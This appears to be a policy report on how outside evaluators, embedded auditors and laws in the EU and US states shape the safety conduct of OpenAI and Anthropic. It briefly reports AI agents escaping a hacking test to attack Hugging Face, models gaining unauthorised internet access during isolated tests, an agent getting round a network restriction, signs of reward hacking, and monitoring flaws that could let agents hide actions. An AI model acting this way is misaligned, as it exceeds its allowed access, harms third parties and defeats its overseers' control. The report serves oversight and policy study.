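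The comparison has a large gap because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they might have been improving from an even worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

### Promises without an inspector

In 2023 the White House drew up eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and the reporting of risks, and 16 companies eventually signed them. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and 11 of them scored zero.

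These scores give a rough idea of what companies do when nobody inspects them and they face no penalty for falling short. They are rough because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero. The top score also didn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI, which received it, had one of the industry's most serious known incidents the following year.

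### Flaws found by government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other sites. The testers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

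The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies. Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025. In response to one weakness the institutes found, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking the method the testers had used.

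Neither institute could fine the companies, but both companies had good commercial reasons to fix the flaws, which an attacker could have used against paying customers. Learning explains these cases better than attention does, because OpenAI does not seem to have put off fixing flaws it already knew about. The testers told it something new, and its engineers could act on it in a day at little cost.

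These are also the cases the companies chose to publish. A developer has little reason to write about a finding it disputed or ignored, so outsiders can't tell what share of findings lead to a fix. None of these examples involved a costly demand, such as delaying a launch.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its Claude models pose low risks, and since 2025 it has asked METR to review some of these reports. For a pilot review in October 2025, it gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The next review covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) assessed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, so Anthropic was revising the report while METR examined it.

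The best-documented case concerns the risk that AI could automate scientific research, and AI research in particular. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it could, but five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

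METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. By 27 April it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and it wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. The Anthropic staff who shared a chat channel with METR's reviewers heard about the problem first. METR could not penalise Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

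Anthropic could make that correction in one sentence, but METR's other objections would be harder to address. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey's title and wording hinted at the answer the company was hoping for, and only employees who gave worrying answers got a follow-up message. METR considered the report's own evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the months that Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use.

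METR had much more access when it returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

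A companion report estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied the same day, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety framework, along with new safety and security measures. The findings had therefore reached someone with the authority to act on them, which Ocasio's theory treats as a large part of getting a company to act, though his immediate response was only a promise.

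Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the eventual response is adequate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

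### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later made some of the most expensive safety decisions any developer has announced. The order of events makes it doubtful that the outside investigators deserve the credit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, and reports by Fortune, Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India give these dates.

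| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July to 11 August | METR and Redwood Research test OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused internal work on Astra, its next model, wherever that work fell short of stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some of its training for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
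| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports on the attack |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts the large run again |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets round a network restriction |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they have access to tools |

OpenAI announced the August pause eight days before the outside reports appeared, so their publication can't have caused it. The investigators might have influenced the pause in private, since they had already been inside the building. But OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents had attacked another company, which was reason enough to pause. It restarted its largest run two days after the reports appeared. The September pause followed an event in one of OpenAI's own training runs, and the company later shelved the release of another model after internal tests.

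According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood, another safety non-profit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Semafor reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attacks. Their work helped establish what had happened, and gave the public and anyone thinking of suing or regulating OpenAI an account that did not come from the company alone.

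The separate test of OpenAI's monitoring had a more direct effect. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and later told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the fixes, whereas an OSHA inspector could have. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently say what OpenAI had removed from it.

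The timing complicates this case too. The test began the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the test. It would probably have fixed serious flaws at any time, but it had an unusually strong reason to do so that month. Earlier in the year, well before either company had disclosed an attack, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and it lists several new weaknesses among the results. Outside testers can evidently find such problems without learning from a crisis where to look.

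### What Anthropic found while preparing for METR

On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. No outside examiner had told Anthropic where to look, so a good comparison may be the coal mines that became safer after a disaster at someone else's mine.

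Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It told the affected organisations and published its account on 9 September.

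Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident because they had to put the files in order for METR, which had not asked about it. Of all the AI cases, this fits the attention account best, because the company already held the evidence and had overlooked it. Deterrence could also have played a part. METR might have spotted the incident in the transcripts Anthropic had agreed to hand over, and a company looks much better if it reports its own mistakes.

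Anthropic described wider changes in a post on 31 August. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists software that blocks unexpected internet use during tests, stronger isolation for the riskiest tests, and a requirement that outside testing firms check their own isolation before they begin. Anthropic also stopped external cyber tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps took staff and training time, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than a corrected sentence would be.

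By then, however, Anthropic was also under a lot of pressure from its own three incidents and from a 4 August report by the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen another Claude model take unauthorised actions on the real internet during a test. Nobody can say how much of the response was due to the institute, to METR or to the incidents.

Anthropic had also made costly changes before any of this became public. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was exploiting loopholes in its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while staff reviewed them, and they found faults in more than 10%. METR's test of its monitoring had ended shortly before the freeze, but nothing published connects the two. A developer can evidently address a neglected hazard without an inspector, at least when the hazard also makes its product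 worse. This repair probably paid for itself, because a model that cheats at its training tasks is worse at real ones.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside examiners visited for a few days or weeks, or worked from documents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike bank supervisors, who can restrict a bank's growth if it ignores them, embedded evaluators can't order a developer to do anything.

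Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by 15 October. They have desks, company laptops and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic is generally willing to share design details after internal approval if the risk seems to justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR keeps the team separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

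METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones METR had earlier in the year. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could still have vetoed even the lightweight review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it did not.

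Anthropic seems to have conceded on these terms quite late. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. This was more than three weeks after Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish "without editorial control". By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

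Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than those in the lowest and will be able to publish without approval.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two were still working out what Faculty could see and report. Anthropic says it wants evaluators who own no part of the company and do not depend on it for money. METR meets that test, since it takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture is a business partner of Anthropic.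 Each has committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, and since late 2025 they have run a joint business group that helps large companies adopt Claude.

Faculty's staff may still disclose what they find. But the auditors in Gujarat who depended on the plants they examined tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, and Accenture would lose business if customers stopped trusting Claude. METR depends on Anthropic differently, because it needs the company's permission to stay.

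METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes nothing from the embedded team. McCandlish said the report on the speed of AI development came from a separate project that began much earlier. Any effect of the embedded evaluators on Anthropic's conduct is therefore still unknown.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the news came in the same week California sued the company, and that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the September White House accord.

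Each organisation has a limited task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have a team of six spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers during training.

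In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators cannot access the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

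The publication rules also differ from Anthropic's. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

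OpenAI made these rules more contentious in the autumn when it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the company said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The three have criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching evaluators haggle over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, and says no colleague had a good answer when asked why this was necessary if Altman had already promised employee-like access.

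These accounts do not directly contradict each other, since the researchers could have been right about the evaluators' access and still have broken a confidentiality rule. The public record does not establish whether they did. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Embedded evaluators depend on such conversations more than inspectors with warrants do, because they have no other way to learn what a company would rather not show them.

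### Anthropic's weaker pause pledge

Anthropic loosened its most important promise even though an outside group, METR, had been reviewing its risk reports since October 2025. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published that month, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

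The attention account explains little here, because managers remembered the pledge and decided that keeping it while rivals carried on would be too costly. Deterrence explains the decision more easily, since Anthropic faced a large commercial loss if it paused and no legal penalty if it rewrote its own policy. The company did lose some trust through the change, because some people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions.

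According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version of the policy requires risk reports every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review them. He considers it a plan, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Outsiders can now see more of what Anthropic knows about its risks, but Anthropic has committed to doing less about them. In the February risk report, for example, the stated consequence of losing confidence that its model could not automate research was having to make future risk reports more comprehensive.

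Despite competition, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August while its rivals kept going, and Anthropic suspended some of its own. Both pauses were short and came just after the companies learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic now argues that a lasting slowdown needs governments and developers to agree on verifiable, enforceable rules.

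### Incidents, press and staff pressure

The largest changes came between July and November 2026, when several pressures on developers coincided. Models had attacked real organisations, and newspapers were covering the attacks. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the main developers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside examiners were also inside both companies for much of that time. Comparing the companies before and after the examinations would therefore measure the combined effect of all these events, much as early OSHA studies confused the effect of an inspection with the effect of the accident that had prompted it.

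Employees have also put pressure on AI developers. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned the same week the company dismissed the three researchers. He said the leading companies were not being nearly careful enough and needed to change their culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Staff like Robinson know about hazards long before an evaluator arrives, and a company that struggles to hire researchers cannot easily ignore its staff. An evaluator's report may work partly by giving these employees evidence to use in arguments with their managers. If so, its effect would depend on who already works there.

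The cases from before July are easier to interpret because no public crisis surrounded CAISI's work in 2025 or METR's review in the spring of 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found within a day. Anthropic was slower, but about seven weeks into the review METR expected it to correct its account of the survey. Both problems needed little effort to fix. The only clear example of a more demanding change without a public crisis is Anthropic's freeze in April, which Anthropic's own staff seem to have started.

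## Legal penalties and inspection powers over AI developers

Most outsiders who have examined AI developers had no power to punish them. But on 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine the companies that provide them. Three American states have passed laws with much smaller fines, though only California's was in force by early December 2026.

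| Measure | Who examines or enforces | Largest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, plus restriction or recall of the model | In force, with no sanction yet against OpenAI or Anthropic |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general, with no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | In force |
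| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires, and the state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
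| Federal FRONTIER Act, July version | An auditor the developer hires, a licensed verification body for the largest firms, and the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | A bill, which its co-author is rewriting |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | None | Voluntary |

### How the European Commission can inspect a model

An EU inspection starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

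Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can send in independent experts and demand technical access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can do so before a model's release.

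Unlike OSHA, the Commission has to give notice, because it must state its reasons in each request for access and allow time to respond. This probably matters little for the model itself, which a developer can't easily make safer in a few days. It could matter more for working habits, such as how carefully staff isolate a dangerous test, because people can improve those before an inspection, as the Los Angeles kitchens did.

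Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk after an evaluation, and can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are formally requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined. If the provider offers its own remedy during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

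The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine. The Commission must first hear the provider's side and show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Detailed rules on evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An earlier draft, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, would have let the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it had finished proving a violation. By contrast, an employer who contests an OSHA citation usually doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case is over.

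### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

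The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent them on a Friday in early November, although Bloomberg's sources say it approached the companies in October. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

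The next step may be a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites people familiar with the matter who expected proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may not have broken the law, because the AI Act exempts some research and the attacks happened during internal tests. But providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development, so the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to do that.

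The Commission also depends heavily on developers to report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. OSHA has a similar problem with employers who don't file their injury records, although employers normally know when a worker has been seriously injured.

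Her questions might therefore make developers safer even if no fine follows. A company has to look for incidents before it can count them. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while gathering files for METR. A company that fears a fine for a misleading answer also has a stronger reason to search properly, so the effects of attention and deterrence would be hard to separate here too.

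### State laws and a developer's own promises

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York requires these reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Before New York's RAISE Act took effect, legislators cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But they also created an office that can write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so developers' duties could grow without another vote.

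Illinois went further on 7 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the offences punishable by a fine.

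The auditor checks whether the developer has kept the promises in its own framework. If Anthropic's framework still contained its old pledge to pause in 2028, an auditor could report any breach of it and the attorney general could seek a fine. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, so it can no longer be penalised for breaking it. A law like this gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

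Because the developer hires the auditor, Illinois also risks repeating the problem in Gujarat, where auditors who depended on polluting factories tended to report that the factories complied. The state does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they were made in good faith (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But someone would have to discover that a statement was false, and the copy the state receives is redacted.

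California legislators have also considered rules for auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a new Virginia law requires officials to study whether independent verification bodies would work.

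### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried compulsory AI audits on a smaller scale. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to have it independently audited for bias every year and to post a summary online. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

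The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. One with an embarrassing audit could avoid posting it by deciding that the law did not apply, and an outsider would have trouble proving that it did.

Enforcement was weak as well. Fines were capped at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. By April 2026 the city was rebuilding its enforcement, according to *New York AI laws, the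 working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), though Braidwood runs a company with a commercial interest in compliance.

Illinois should avoid the worst of this. A revenue threshold leaves much less room for argument than a definition of screening software, and few companies will cross it, so officials will notice if a report doesn't arrive. They will find it harder to tell whether the audit was any good.

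### Federal investigations and promises

The US had no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Federal pressure on developers came mainly from an investigation and a voluntary agreement.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Like an OSHA citation, such an order would make a second offence much more expensive than the first.

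Also in September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it. A company that falsely claims to follow it could still face an FTC complaint for deception.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest would also have to give a licensed verification body access to unredacted records at any time. If that body thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

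The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to deal with the Gujarat problem by making a lenient report risky for the verification body. Under the bill, a body would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. But the developer would still choose the body.

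None of this is close to becoming law. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without her Republican co-author. The July version would have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois require. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws survive, but her office had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

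### What the maximum fines are worth

Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure, about $124,000 a minute, is unaudited and assumes that a recent month's revenue will continue for a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8 minutes |
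| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| A later violation under New York's original law | $30 million | 4 hours |
| Breaking an emergency order for 30 days under the July FRONTIER bill | $300 million | 1.7 days |
| EU maximum, 3% of a year's revenue | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

If Illinois proved ten violations and counted the last nine as later violations, the maximum penalty would be $28 million, or just under four hours' revenue.

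Suppose a developer could release a model a month early by skipping some required tests. Nobody outside these companies knows what that month would be worth, but if the new model raised revenue by 10%, it would bring in about $540 million. The state fines are less than 1% of that, so they would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to be fined.

The EU maximum is large enough to matter. In Becker's model, a company that does not mind risk would wait if

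probability of the fine > gain from early release ÷ size of the fine

which here is $540 million ÷ $1.95 billion, or about 28%. If running the model used up half the extra revenue, the gain would be $270 million and a 14% chance would be enough.

However, the EU bases its maximum on the previous financial year's turnover. If a developer's revenue had tripled since then, the maximum would fall to $650 million, less than four days of current revenue. The chance of a full fine would then have to exceed 83% to outweigh a $540 million gain. A percentage fine therefore deters a fast-growing company less than it first appears to. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, so it may well impose less than the maximum.

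The probability of a fine is harder to estimate than its size. A developer is much more likely to be examined than an ordinary American workplace, which OSHA might visit once in a century or two. The AI Office questioned more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. Developers can reasonably doubt whether the Commission will punish what it finds, especially since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The first penalty, if there is one, could affect many companies besides the one that pays it, as penalties did among American paper mills.

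### Costs beyond the fine

Losing access to a market could cost a developer more than the largest fine. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a fifth of that $65 billion came from the EU, a ban would cost nearly $1.1 billion in sales each month, and two months of lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the Commission might restrict only one model and customers could use an older one. A developer might still take the threat of a restriction or recall more seriously than a fine it could pay from a week or two of sales.

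People harmed by an AI system may also sue. They can't sue under the New York or Illinois safety laws, which only the state can enforce, but they can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence. They could use a published audit or incident report as evidence. No single cap applies to damages, and a company whose model helped cause a disaster could face claims far larger than any state fine.

In California, covered employees can also sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections, while the RAISE Act has none. Such protections make regulators more likely to hear about a hazard.

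Damage to a company's reputation is the hardest of these costs to estimate. Business customers might leave a developer after a bad audit, or stay because its competitors look no safer. If the fines in American state law deter anyone, they probably do so through the publicity and lawsuits that come with them.

### Companies that acted before enforcement

Developers made some changes before anyone could fine them. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, more than a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

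The threat of enforcement is a good explanation for why companies signed the code. The code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with duties they already have, and the Commission must take commitments under it into account when it sets a fine. Signing was therefore an easy way to reduce legal risk. It is weak evidence that the companies became safer, since many already had safety frameworks and could have signed without changing much.

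Companies that had ignored the law provide a better test. Developers had to publish a summary of their training data from August 2025, but a year later more than 30 companies had not done so. Some may have had extra time because their models were already on the market, but for many of them a legal duty without a fine had evidently not been enough. If most publish soon after receiving the AI Office's letter, that would show formal questions can get companies to comply, but not whether the companies feared a fine or had just never got round to publishing.

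The threat of penalties explains changes to safety frameworks less well. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge less than two months after California's law, which can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, took effect. But a $1 million fine is tiny beside the cost of pausing while rivals carry on, so the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid liability.

European pressure might have contributed to the offers of greater access for outside evaluators. The August requests included questions about how companies used outside experts to test their models, and Amodei proposed embedded evaluators about two weeks later. But the attacks on other organisations had given both the Commission and the developers reason to act, so the order of events is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

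## Designing oversight that uses both attention and penalties

A regulator with a fixed budget has to decide how often to inspect, whether to give notice, who should hear the results and what to do about a firm that ignores them. Deterrence and attention imply the same choice in some of these cases and different choices in others. Since neither account explains all the evidence, the design should still do some good if one of them is mostly wrong.

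### How often to visit

Becker's theory favours rare visits and heavy fines. On the attention account, the visits matter in themselves and their effect fades.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this fading could matter. Suppose a visit cuts harm at a plant by 20%, the effect halves every year, and each new visit restores it to 20%. If visits are T years apart, the average cut is

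20% × (1 − 2^−T) ÷ (0.693 × T)

| Time between visits | Average cut at each plant | Plants covered by one visit a year | Total cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 1 | 14 |
| 2 years | 11% | 2 | 22 |
| 4 years | 7% | 4 | 27 |

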